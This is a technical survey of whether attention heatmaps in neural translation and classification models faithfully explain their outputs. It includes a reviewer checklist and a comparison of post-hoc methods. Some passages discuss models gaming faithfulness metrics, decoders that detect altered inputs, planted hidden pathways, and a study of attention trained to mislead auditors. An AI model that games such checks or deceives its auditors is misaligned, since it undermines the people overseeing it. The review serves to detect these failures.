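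Near-equal weights are especially vulnerable when the perturbation acts on the scores before the softmax. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, calculated how much attention weight a small change in the scores can move. If the largest weight is $1-\kappa$ and at least one half, the sensitivity is $4\kappa(1-\kappa)$, which is 0.36 for (0.90, 0.10) and almost 1.0 for (0.52, 0.48). The same change can therefore move nearly three times as much weight in the second case, where the gap between the weights is also twenty times smaller. Attention can become sharper without much reducing this sensitivity. In three GPT-2-style models, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174 early in training, but the typical sensitivity stayed close to its maximum.

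### Training for both

No published model appears to have been trained with both a faithfulness and a stability objective. The condition above suggests how to combine them. The developer first chooses the size of the shift $m$ that should not matter. A sensible choice is the smallest difference in weight that a reader could see in the heatmap, perhaps 0.05. The developer can then count how many output tokens have a gap of more than $2m$ between their two largest weights. If most do, the two objectives rarely conflict.

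The loss needs a rule that keeps the two terms apart. Let $d_k$ be the amount of weight that stress test $k$ moves, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and the altered weights. The faithfulness term should apply only where $d_k$ is well above $m$:

$$\ell_t = -\log p(y_t \mid c_t) + \lambda_F \sum_{k:\, d_k > 4m} w_k \log p(\hat y_t \mid c_t^{(k)}) + \lambda_S \max_{d(\alpha_t, \alpha') \le m} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid c'_t)\big)$$

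Here $c'_t$ is the context vector under the slightly shifted weights $\alpha'$, and $d(\alpha_t, \alpha')$ is the amount of weight that the shift moves. The factor of 4 is only a starting point, and the faithfulness term still needs its limit of −2.5. Without the rule, the faithfulness term would push the output to change even when the Uniform test barely changes the weights. If the original weights were (0.52, 0.48), for example, the test moves just 0.02 of weight, a change that the stability term is supposed to make harmless. It is also better to measure the shift in weights, as SEAT does, than in scores, because readers see the weights and the same change in scores can produce very different changes in them.

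A high stability score means little if the model still ignores its attention, so it is safer to train for translation first, then add the faithfulness term, and add the stability term only if small shifts change many tokens. After each stage, the developer should measure $F(M)$ and the share of tokens that change under shifts of size $m$. If adding the stability term lowers $F(M)$, $\lambda_S$ is too high.

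When two source words compete for a token's highest attention weight and the gap between them is small, the only real remedy is to widen it. An entropy penalty does this. It doesn't raise faithfulness by itself, but it could offset the slight spreading of attention that came with the faithfulness term. For tokens that still have two almost equally relevant source words, a heatmap that marks both as candidates is more accurate than one trained to favour one of them.

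## Checking that a higher score means a more faithful explanation

Fine-tuning with the faithfulness loss raised $F(M)$ for the German-English model from about 46% to 87%, so its output changes far more often when the attention weights change. The heatmaps are better explanations only if this happens because the decoder now takes its information from the source position with the largest weight. The score could also rise for other reasons, and a developer can test for most of them.

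### Training on the tests that grade the model

Moradi and colleagues used the same three alterations in the loss, in the choice of checkpoint and in the final score. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the danger of optimizing for a score as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A score may be valid for the systems that exist when researchers introduce it, then stop being valid as developers build new systems to raise it. $F(M)$ was a reasonable measure for ordinary models, but it is weaker evidence about a model trained to raise it.

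The problem is that the decoder may have learned to react to three particular alterations. Luck in picking the checkpoint matters little. With 139,465 test tokens, the random error in a score of 87% is about 0.1 percentage points, or somewhat more because tokens in the same sentence are related.

Moradi and colleagues found that training on one stress test mostly improved the scores on the other two. But all three tests take the largest weight away from its position, so success on one is limited evidence of how the model responds to other kinds of change.

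A developer should therefore keep some alterations out of training and use them for testing, including some that should change the output and some that shouldn't. For the first kind, the developer can use the attention weights from another step of the same translation. When the model is about to write "century", the developer gives the decoder the weights from the step at which it wrote "law", which are presumably mostly on "zákon". The decoder already received the resulting context vector at that other step, so the vector is not abnormal in itself. If the decoder reads the source sentence through its attention, "century" should become less probable and "law" more probable. A decoder that had only learned to avoid its original word would switch to an unrelated one.

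For the second kind, the tester can use OnlyMax and KeepMaxUniformOthers, which keep the largest weight in place. If far fewer content words stay the same under these changes in the fine-tuned model than in the ordinary one, the fine-tuned model has probably become sensitive to any change in its weights.

### Reacting to abnormal context vectors

A decoder could also pass the stress tests by detecting that something is wrong with its context vector. The attention formulas show that a simple signal is available. The score $a(s_t, h_i) = s_t^\top W_a h_i$ measures how well an encoder state matches the decoder state. Applied to the whole context vector, it gives the average score under the current weights:

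$$s_t^\top W_a c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, a(s_t, h_i)$$

Softmax gives the largest weights to the highest scores, so this average is high under the true weights. Each stress test lowers it. Uniform gives low scores as much weight as high ones, ZeroOutMax removes the highest score, and RandomPermute moves the largest weight to a position with a lower score. The only exceptions are ties. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the averages are:

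| Weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| True weights (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) | 2.65 |
| Uniform | 1.33 |
| ZeroOutMax, rescaled | 0.73 |
| RandomPermute | 0.24 to 1.19, depending on the shuffle |

The output layer receives both $s_t$ and $c_t$, so it could learn a rough version of this comparison. A decoder could then predict "century" from "for the last", but output a different word if the context vector doesn't match its state. Its $F(M)$ would be close to 1, although it would not have used "sto" to choose "century".

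No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis on a model trained with the faithfulness loss, but there is evidence that something similar can happen when the tests remove words instead of changing attention weights. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised the faithfulness scores of BERT classifiers without changing their predictions or explanations on normal inputs. Their approach works because a text with words removed is easy to tell from an ordinary one. One of the scores measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. On film reviews, this score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.65, more than the 0.38 of the best method they left unoptimised.

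Similar doubts apply to research that explains networks by overwriting part of their internal state and observing the output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that three common methods of this kind produce states unlike those the network reaches by itself. They call the difference harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. A pernicious difference may produce the output the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason.

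Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and then ran about 1.4 million interventions. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt. Two common measures of distance from normal states could not identify which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway, and on a pronoun task they did worse than chance for every model. A developer therefore can't rule out such a pathway by checking that the altered context vectors lie close to normal ones.

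When Liu and Chen optimised interventions to produce the expected answer, 81 to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task ran mainly through planted pathways of the three more visible types. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on units outside their normal range, though the figure was about 30% for one restricted method on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. Hidden pathways thus seem to be rare without an optimisation process that searches for them. Training with the faithfulness loss is such a process, because it adjusts the decoder until the altered context vectors change the output.

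The best reply is that fine-tuning makes the altered vectors familiar to the model, which is one of the conditions *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets for a faithful explanation. But familiarity is not enough here, because the loss uses the altered vectors only to train the model to stop predicting the original word.

Deleting source words is a better way to decide. The tester removes "sto" from the Czech sentence, runs the encoder again and lets the model compute new attention weights, with the English beginning held fixed. The weights are now the model's own, so the context vector matches the decoder state and a mismatch detector has nothing to react to. If the model still writes "century", it didn't need the word. The two tests together give four outcomes:

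| | Output changes when "sto" is deleted | Output stays when "sto" is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes under ZeroOutMax** | The weight and the word both matter | The decoder may be reacting to the altered vector |
| **Output stays under ZeroOutMax** | The word's information arrives by another route | Neither matters, so the heatmap misleads |

The developer should compare these counts before and after fine-tuning. If $F(M)$ rises by 41 points but the share of words that change after a deletion stays about the same, most of the gain is probably in the upper right cell.

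Deletion can also produce odd inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that an instruction-tuned Gemma model's inputs often counted as out of distribution after researchers erased or masked important words, or blocked attention to them, but not after another model replaced the words with suitable alternatives. For translation, the tester could replace "sto" with "deset" ("ten"), which leaves a normal Czech phrase about the last ten years. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) removes tokens in three ways (cutting them out, setting their attention weights to zero and substituting a mask token) and averages the results. Reporting each result separately is more informative, because a disagreement between them may reveal a problem with odd inputs.

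### Graded changes

The stress tests also change the weights by very different amounts, which $F(M)$ does not account for. For weights of (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), ZeroOutMax moves 0.70 of the weight, Uniform moves 0.45, and a typical RandomPermute moves about 0.65. In a sentence where the largest weight is 0.20, ZeroOutMax moves only 0.20.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, identify this problem in experiments that switch off a component of a language model. They studied four models that judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version that has the opposite answer. If a unit's activation is $a$ for the original and $a'$ for its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$, then setting the activation to $v$ is a dose of

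$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

The dose is +1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. Suppose $a$ is 4 and $a'$ is 2. Setting the unit to zero, the most common way to switch it off, gives a dose of −3, far outside the range between the two statements' values. The dose from this operation varies with the pair of statements, and the experimenter usually doesn't know it.

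The behaviour was more regular with controlled doses. Ahmad and colleagues measured how 81 later units contributed to the answer as they varied the dose, and 68 had a reliable response that fit a straight line between −1 and +1. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two held-out doses, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The study covers one task and one output position, so the straight line may not apply to translation, but the same design can be used there.

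A tester can mix the true attention weights with the altered ones:

$$\alpha_t(q) = (1-q)\,\alpha_t + q\,\alpha'_t$$

At $q = 0$ the weights are the true ones, and at $q = 1$ they are those of the stress test. The context vector moves in a straight line between its two values. The tester records the log-odds of the original word against the most likely alternative at, say, $q$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the decoder combines evidence from the source words, the log-odds should fall steadily. If they stay flat and then drop sharply, the decoder probably has a threshold for abnormal vectors. The output layer is not linear, so some curvature is normal, and the ordinary model's curve is the right comparison. A plot of the share of changed tokens against the amount of weight moved is also useful, since changing more of a good explanation should have a larger effect.

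Liu and Chen suggest another check, which is to limit each later unit to the range of values it takes in normal runs and see whether the decision stays the same. For a translation model, the tester would limit the output layer's units during a stress test. If the original word then returns, the change of word depended on abnormal activity. The method worked well when the planted pathways pushed single units out of their normal range, but was unreliable when every unit stayed within it, so a clean result doesn't rule out a shortcut.

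### Weights on encoder states and the words behind them

Even when a decoder uses its context vector properly, its output depends on encoder states, which a heatmap labels with words. Tutek and Šnajder point out that a weight over a recurrent encoder applies to a word in its context, not to the word alone. For example, a bidirectional encoder could store the information for "century" at the position of the full stop. If the model put its largest weight there, removing that weight would change the output and $F(M)$ would be high, but the heatmap would highlight the full stop instead of "century".

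Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, offer evidence that encoders can move information in this way. Their AtteFa metric builds on the adversaries of Wiegreffe and Pinter, but trains them with a different loss:

$$\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b)}{0.5} - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_a, \alpha_b)}{0.693}$$

The first fraction measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and the second measures how much their attention weights differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Dividing each distance by its largest possible value removes the need for a setting that balances the two. AtteFa is the first fraction divided by the second, capped at 1. A score near 0 means a model with very different attention weights can make the same predictions.

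One test of the metric, AtteFa, used artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words, in which one word expressed a sentiment and every other word was "something". Ideally, attention would go to the sentiment word. AtteFa was 0.82 with an encoder that processes each word separately, and 0.03 with an LSTM, averaged over nine random starting points. The LSTM adversary still reached an F1 score of 0.947 with almost completely different attention weights, presumably because its encoder had copied the sentiment to other positions. On six real datasets, AtteFa was between 0.01 and 0.12 for the LSTM and between 0.19 and 0.44 for the word-by-word encoder.

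The low LSTM scores are more informative than the higher ones. An adversary can assign a probability of 0.5 to every input and attend to different words than the original model does. If the original model is confident, the first fraction is then 0.5 and the second is 1, so AtteFa is 0.5 and the loss is lower than if the adversary had copied the original. This seems to have happened with the simpler encoder on reviews with two, five or ten useful words, where AtteFa was about 0.50 and the adversary's average F1 was 0.22 or less. A score of 0.5 may therefore be weak evidence of how faithful the weights are.

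AtteFa also covers only binary classifiers with a single set of attention weights. Because it trains a second model, it shows what the architecture allows, not how a particular fine-tuned decoder behaves. Its main lesson for translation is that developers should check where the information is stored after training with the faithfulness loss, since the loss can change the encoder too. Moradi and colleagues report how spread out the attention was after fine-tuning, but not whether the largest weights had moved to other words.

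One defence is to claim only that the weights explain the encoder states. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, grouped encoder states by the rank of their attention weight and estimated each group's mutual information with the output, or how much the states reveal about it. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, higher weights consistently went with more informative states. Scaled dot-product attention, the closest of their three types to Moradi's scoring function, did worse. The ranking broke down when weights were nearly equal. These results make attention a fair guide to the encoder states, but they don't show that it is a fair guide to the words, which are what a translator reading a heatmap wants to know about.

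To check directly whether an encoder state represents the word at its position, the tester can run the encoder on the sentence with "deset" instead of "sto" and save the new state at that position. The tester then swaps it into the original sentence's states, keeping the other states, the attention weights and the decoder state unchanged. If the model writes "decade" or "ten" instead of "century", the state carries the word at its position. If the output changes only when the tester replaces the neighbouring states too, information about the word has spread to them, and the heatmap should perhaps show phrases instead of single words.

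### What an unchanged output proves

Madsen and colleagues objected to Jain and Wallace's tests because a network may never produce the altered weights by itself. The stress tests are open to the same objection. If it is right, the 46% for the ordinary translation model does not reliably measure how faithful that model was, since some words may have survived because the decoder handles unfamiliar vectors unpredictably.

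The objection applies equally to the 87%. If unnatural weights make an unchanged output poor evidence of unfaithfulness, they also make a changed output poor evidence of faithfulness. A developer who cites Madsen and colleagues to defend an ordinary model therefore can't use $F(M)$ as evidence that a fine-tuned model is faithful. The objection is weaker for the borrowed weights described above, because the model did produce them for the same sentence.

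Contradictory weights can also be harmless when the source sentence contains the same information twice. Madsen and colleagues designed a test, Recursive ROAR, to account for such repetition. It masks the 10% of words that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model, computes a new explanation and masks the next 10%, until no words are left. If "great" and "really liked" both mark a review as positive, a good explanation will rank the second highly once the first is masked. The test plots the model's performance as more words are masked, and does the same for words masked at random. The score is the area between the two curves as a percentage of the largest area possible, so 0 means the explanation is no better than random.

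For an LSTM classifier, attention scored 78% on the hardest set of reasoning questions, 67% on the diabetes notes and 30% on IMDB reviews. It scored 8% on the anaemia notes, where the uncertainty was almost as large as the score. Attention was among the best methods on every dataset except SST, where it scored 16% and integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, scored 38%. Attention can therefore be a good guide on some tasks without special training.

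Remove-and-retrain is hard to apply to translation because each output word has its own most-attended source word, so there is no single set of words to mask in a sentence. Testing ten masking levels, with words chosen by attention and at random, would also require training about 20 models, or 100 with five random seeds. At twelve hours per model, as in Moradi and colleagues' experiments, 100 models would take 50 days of computing. The method also evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, so it couldn't show whether one fine-tuned checkpoint had improved. Deleting or replacing source words without retraining is less rigorous but can show this.

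### Heatmaps that look right

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that training can produce models whose attention weights might mislead an auditor about what the models rely on. A reviewer should therefore not accept a convincing heatmap as evidence, whether or not the developer intended to mislead. Two studies from 2026 examine what happens when training makes heatmaps look better, but both use image classifiers and Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from gradients rather than attention weights.

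Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, claim that better-placed heatmaps are also more faithful. Their loss uses the outline of the object in each training image:

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda\,(H_{out} - H_{in})$$

$H_{in}$ and $H_{out}$ are the average heat inside and outside the outline. They trained six networks on three datasets (breast ultrasound, pets and flowers) with ten-fold cross-validation, and mainly compared their method with training that used rough outlines from a general-purpose image model. To test faithfulness, they blacked out pixels from the most to the least highlighted and recorded the model's confidence, then restored pixels to a black image in the same order. The area under the confidence curve was 39% lower for removal and 35.3% higher for insertion, both improvements.

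The loss contains neither test, so the models were not trained on the measures used to evaluate them. But each model's own heatmap determined which pixels were removed first. The new heatmaps overlapped the object by 34 to 81%, and those of the comparison models by only 2 to 13%. Blacking out the object early would reduce almost any classifier's confidence. The results therefore show that the new heatmaps are better at identifying pixels that matter, but not that the models rely on different pixels than before. Removing the same pixels in the same order for every model would separate the improvement in the heatmaps from any change in what the models rely on.

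Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result with a different loss in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. The loss rewards a model if its heatmap moves with the image when the image is flipped or cropped, and it doesn't use outlines. They tested it on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, where the model had to recognise which of three types of tumour a scan showed.

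| Measure | Ordinary training | With the heatmap loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Hottest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Confidence as highlighted pixels return (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Confidence as highlighted pixels go (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Effect of removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

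The heatmaps clearly moved towards the tumours, but one faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one did not change. The improvement and the decline were both smaller than the variation between the five groups of test patients. The study shows that moving a heatmap closer to the tumour is not evidence that it has become more faithful. Earlier research had found that a model can identify the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. The study used one dataset, one network and one random seed, so it can't rule out that such training sometimes helps.

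Akter and colleagues recommend measuring and separately reporting the property that the loss targets, agreement with human annotations, and the model's actual reliance on its input. They did not measure the first of these, beyond a few example images. For the faithfulness loss, the three measurements are $F(M)$, agreement with word alignments, and what happens when source words are removed. Moradi and colleagues report only $F(M)$.

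### A checklist for reviewers

No single test can replace the others. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the disagreement to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open, such as which changes to try, which response counts as favourable and how to combine the results. A reviewer should therefore ask why a developer made these choices. For $F(M)$, the choices are to try three altered sets of weights, to count a change in the most probable word as favourable, and to require that a token change under all three sets.

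The choice of test should depend on how the heatmap will be used. If a translator uses it to find the source word behind a mistake, the test should delete source words and focus on content words. If an engineer uses it to find out why sentences end too early, only the end-of-sentence tokens matter, and an average over the whole output is almost useless.

| Question for the developer | Convincing answer | Warning sign |
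|---|---|---|
| What does the heatmap claim, and for whom? | A stated use, with a test that fits it | "More faithful" with no further definition |
| Which alterations did the loss use? | Scores on alterations kept out of training and checkpoint selection | The same tests in the loss and in the results |
| How many shuffles did RandomPermute allow? | A fixed number, the same for every model | Shuffling until the output changes |
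| Does the output stay when it should? | About as many words survive OnlyMax as before fine-tuning | Almost any change to the weights changes the word |
| What does the model write instead? | Words that fit the newly attended source position | Unrelated words |
| Does the output depend on the source words? | Deleting or replacing the top word changes the output more often than before | $F(M)$ rises and the effect of deletion doesn't |
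| How does the effect grow with the size of the change? | A curve over several mixtures, next to that of the ordinary model | One result for the largest change only |
| Where did the attention go? | The top source word is mostly the same after fine-tuning, or the developer explains the shift | More weight on punctuation or sentence endings |
| Does one model have both the faithfulness and the quality? | $F(M)$ and BLEU from the same checkpoints, over several random seeds | Separate models for the two results |
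| Do all the measures agree? | Every result, including those that got worse | A single favourable score |

A reviewer with access to the model should run at least one test that the developer did not know about in advance. Replacing source words is the best choice, since it needs no access to the attention weights and works for both LSTMs and Transformers.

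## Choosing between training for faithfulness and post-hoc interpretation

Without retraining a translation model, a developer can use post-hoc methods to investigate why it wrote "century". These methods measure how the model's output responds to its inputs. Training with the faithfulness loss produces a second model, whose attention weights may be better explanations, but users may still be relying on the first one.

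### How post-hoc methods score a source word

These methods score each source word for one output token, while the English words already written stay fixed. The network represents each word by a vector, its embedding $x_i$. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of "century". The simplest score is the length of the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, which measures how strongly the probability responds to small changes in the embedding. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$, estimates what the word contributed. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call the first quantity sensitivity and the second saliency. A model can be very sensitive at a position where the actual word contributed little.

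Gradients can also be misleadingly small when the model is confident. Suppose the output is $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $x$ is 5, so the probability is 0.993. The gradient is only 0.007, and gradient times input gives 0.03, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the probability to 0.5. Integrated gradients, a more expensive method, averages the gradient over $S$ steps between a neutral baseline $x'$, such as all zeros, and the real input:

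$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{S}(x - x')\right)$$

In the example this gives 0.49, the full difference between 0.993 and 0.5. With enough steps, all the word scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real sentence and the baseline.

Deletion, which requires no calculus, removes a word, runs the model again and records how much the probability falls, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. The table gives an example with invented probabilities for the Czech phrase "za posledních sto let" ("over the last hundred years") when the English translation so far is "for the last".

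| Word removed | Probability of "century" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| "za" (over) | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| "posledních" (last) | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| "sto" (hundred) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| "let" (years) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "last", from the English | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The scores of the four Czech words add up to 0.99, more than the original 0.80. "Century" needs both "sto" and "let", so removing either one causes most of the drop, and each is credited with nearly all of it. When two words carry the same information, removing either one changes little because the other is still there, so both score close to zero.

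The last row does not appear in the heatmaps of an LSTM translation model, which attends only to the source sentence. If "last" had a high score and all the Czech words had low ones, the developer would know that the decoder had predicted "century" from the English.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs of that layer. In the basic rule for a layer that adds up weighted inputs $a_i w_i$, input $i$ receives

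$$R_i = \frac{a_i w_i}{\sum_j a_j w_j}\, R$$

where $R$ is the relevance of the layer's output. If the weighted inputs are 3, 2 and −1 and $R$ is 2, they receive 1.5, 1 and −0.5, which again add up to 2. When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become enormous, so implementations usually add a small constant to it. The method needs separate rules for LSTM layers and a custom backward pass. Bastings and Filippova cite an earlier comparison on text classification in which it worked better than gradients.

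### The argument for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova observe that most papers about attention as explanation aim, usually without saying so, to find the inputs that mattered most for a prediction. The implied user is a model developer, who cares more about faithfulness than plausibility. For this goal and user, Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to choose attention over saliency methods. Saliency methods follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in that computation, where the encoder may already have mixed information from different words. Researchers also often test attention by comparing it with gradients, as Jain and Wallace did and as Lu and colleagues did with their masks. Bastings and Filippova ask why, if gradients are the standard, researchers don't use them directly.

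Convenience is not much of a defence either, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the two premises and that attention may suit other users and goals. They cite a study in which people did a task faster with attention trained on human-marked words than with random or ordinary attention. They admit that saliency methods can be unreliable, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense. Most of the debate they review concerns classifiers, and they note that attention matters far more in translation.

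The best reply from the training side is in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but people want to know what happens without the word. The two agree only if the model is roughly linear over that range, and nothing in ordinary training makes it so. Deletion has the other problem, that the model may never have seen a sentence with a hole in it. Besides training on the altered states, the paper requires that an explanation predict the effect of an intervention in advance, to within a tolerance $\xi$:

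$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the output token's logit and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ the change that the explanation predicts.

This is a strong objection to careless post-hoc work, but it isn't an argument for using attention weights instead. Even after fine-tuning with the faithfulness loss, a weight of 0.7 on "sto" can't be used to calculate the probability of "century" without that word. A deletion score automatically meets the condition for single words, because it is the measured effect, but it can fail for pairs, as the sum of 0.99 shows. The paper's remedy for input words is to train the model on randomly masked text, so that missing words are a normal input, and then to score words by masking them. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of comparable models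 that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. So the reply is a good argument for training a model to support deletion, rather than for training its attention to be faithful. A translation developer could try this by masking random source words during training.

### Evidence from translation

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, compared integrated gradients with attention on Transformers and a recurrent model. They added up each source word's contributions to the whole translation, altered the highest-scoring words and measured how far BLEU fell. Altering the five words that integrated gradients scored highest in each Chinese sentence lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than altering five random words, and by about 1 point more than altering the five that attention scored highest. The methods ranked in the same order in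 six translation directions, and whether the words were deleted, had their embeddings blanked out or were replaced with others of the same part of speech.

Blanking out embeddings slightly favours integrated gradients, which uses blank embeddings as its baseline, but the method also did best under the other two changes. A more serious limitation is that BLEU compares the output with a human translation, so removing a source word that caused a mistake may barely lower the score, even though developers are looking for such words. The test also covers whole sentences, not the individual output words that a heatmap is supposed to explain.

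Their second experiment is closer to practical use. Annotators checked a Transformer's translations of 500 Chinese sentences and marked 553 source words, in 178 of the sentences, that it had failed to translate properly. The researchers then flagged the words with the lowest importance under each method as probable omissions. When they flagged 15% of the words, integrated gradients reached an F1 score of 0.342, deletion (the change in BLEU after blanking out one word) 0.192, and attention 0.119. All three scores are too low to rely on, and attention was almost useless.

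In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested explanation methods against the translation model's own word choices rather than human translations. For each output word, an explanation method picks the most important source word and the most important English word written so far. A small proxy model then learns to predict the translation model's choice from those two words alone. If the method picked well, the proxy should agree with the translation model. The table gives the proxy's perplexity for Transformers. A perplexity of 5.5 means the proxy was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely words.

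| Task | Deletion | Gradient length | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English, 167,000 pairs | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| German-English, 4.5 million pairs | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| Chinese-English, 22 million pairs | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| French-English, 40.8 million pairs | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

On the three large tasks, the proxy was trained on a sample of a million pairs. Deletion ranked first on every task, and attention did fairly well in third place. Gradient times input did very badly, although Bastings and Filippova count it as a measure of saliency. The length of the gradient, which measures only sensitivity, did much better. A post-hoc method is therefore not guaranteed to give a good explanation, and replacing attention with the wrong gradient method would have given a worse one.

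The test probably exaggerates the gap between attention and deletion. Deletion and gradients score words after the model has chosen its output, so the words they pick can help reveal it. The model computes its attention weights before it chooses, so an attention heatmap is the same whether the model goes on to write "century" or "decade", and it can't explain the choice between them.

The ranking was somewhat different when the methods were compared with human word alignments. The proxy test put attention behind gradient length, but on one Chinese-English test set attention agreed better with the human alignments, with an error rate of 42.1% against 49.3%.

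Moradi and colleagues object that Li and colleagues use human references to evaluate their explanations. That seems to be a misreading, since the proxy learns from the translation model's own predictions and the human alignments serve only as a comparison. Moradi and colleagues leave open whether their fine-tuned models would do better on this score. The experiment would be easy to run, because Li and colleagues used German-English data from the same competition. However, the two translation models write different words, and if the fine-tuned one writes more predictable English, its proxy will score better regardless of its attention weights. Running deletion on both models as well would show how much of any improvement comes from the attention weights.

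### Training a model and then reading it with other tools

Some methods combine the two routes. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, froze a trained Transformer and added one attention layer on top, which they trained to predict the next word a second time. The new layer omits the shortcut connection that lets information bypass attention in an ordinary Transformer layer, so its prediction has to come from the attention-weighted source sentence. The faithfulness loss uses a penalty to encourage the same dependence. For German-English, the alignment error rate was 50.9% with averaged Transformer attention and 27.1% with the new layer. Adjusting the weights afterwards to favour the word in the actual translation reduced it to 21.2%, about the same as a standard statistical alignment tool (21.4%).

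The translations don't change, which is a major advantage of this design. But the extra layer uses the new attention weights for its own prediction, and the Transformer may have reached the same word in another way. Also, alignment error measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) presents REGEX, which retrains a BERT classifier so that post-hoc methods work better on it. One part of the loss makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Another pulls its attention towards the scores from integrated gradients, for the full text and for a version without the lowest-scoring words. Training takes 2.1 times as long, but running the model takes no extra computation.

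They tested the result with comprehensiveness, a normalised measure of how much confidence the model loses without the highlighted words, and sufficiency, which measures how well it keeps its prediction with only those words. When they interpreted the model on SST with DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with a reference value, sufficiency rose from 0.42 to 0.71 and comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.52. Changes in F1 on the six datasets ranged from −0.8 to +1.8 points.

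The abstract reports improvement "in all settings", but the results contradict this. For plain attention, comprehensiveness fell on all three sets of Amazon reviews, in one case from 0.31 to 0.14. Most of the gain came from the robustness training. DeepLift's comprehensiveness on SST was 0.17 without that training, compared with 0.44 without the attention part. The model also trains on texts that have lost their least important words, which partly resemble those in the sufficiency test. This is a milder case of training on the test metric.

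The REGEX experiments trained a classifier from four random starting points and compared the quarter of words that each version ranked highest. For two versions trained without REGEX, an average of 36% of the words on either list were on both. With REGEX, the figure was 49%. Two models with the same data and design can thus have quite different explanations, so a heatmap from a retrained model is weak evidence about the model it replaced.

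### Language models since 2025

Post-hoc methods have had to adapt to models that generate long texts, and recent results for them are less favorable than those of the translation studies. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a common faithfulness test. The test keeps each input word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and looks better. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and did better on the test than integrated gradients, which kept 18.

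They corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of words, and tested eight methods and random scores on Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No method was clearly best at finding words sufficient for the output. Last-layer attention averaged 0.493 on one model and 0.461 on the other. The best methods averaged 0.505 and 0.467, and random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365. When they removed the important words instead, attention was slightly worse than random on one model. In one example they plotted, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words, so the exact ranking of the top few words may not mean much.

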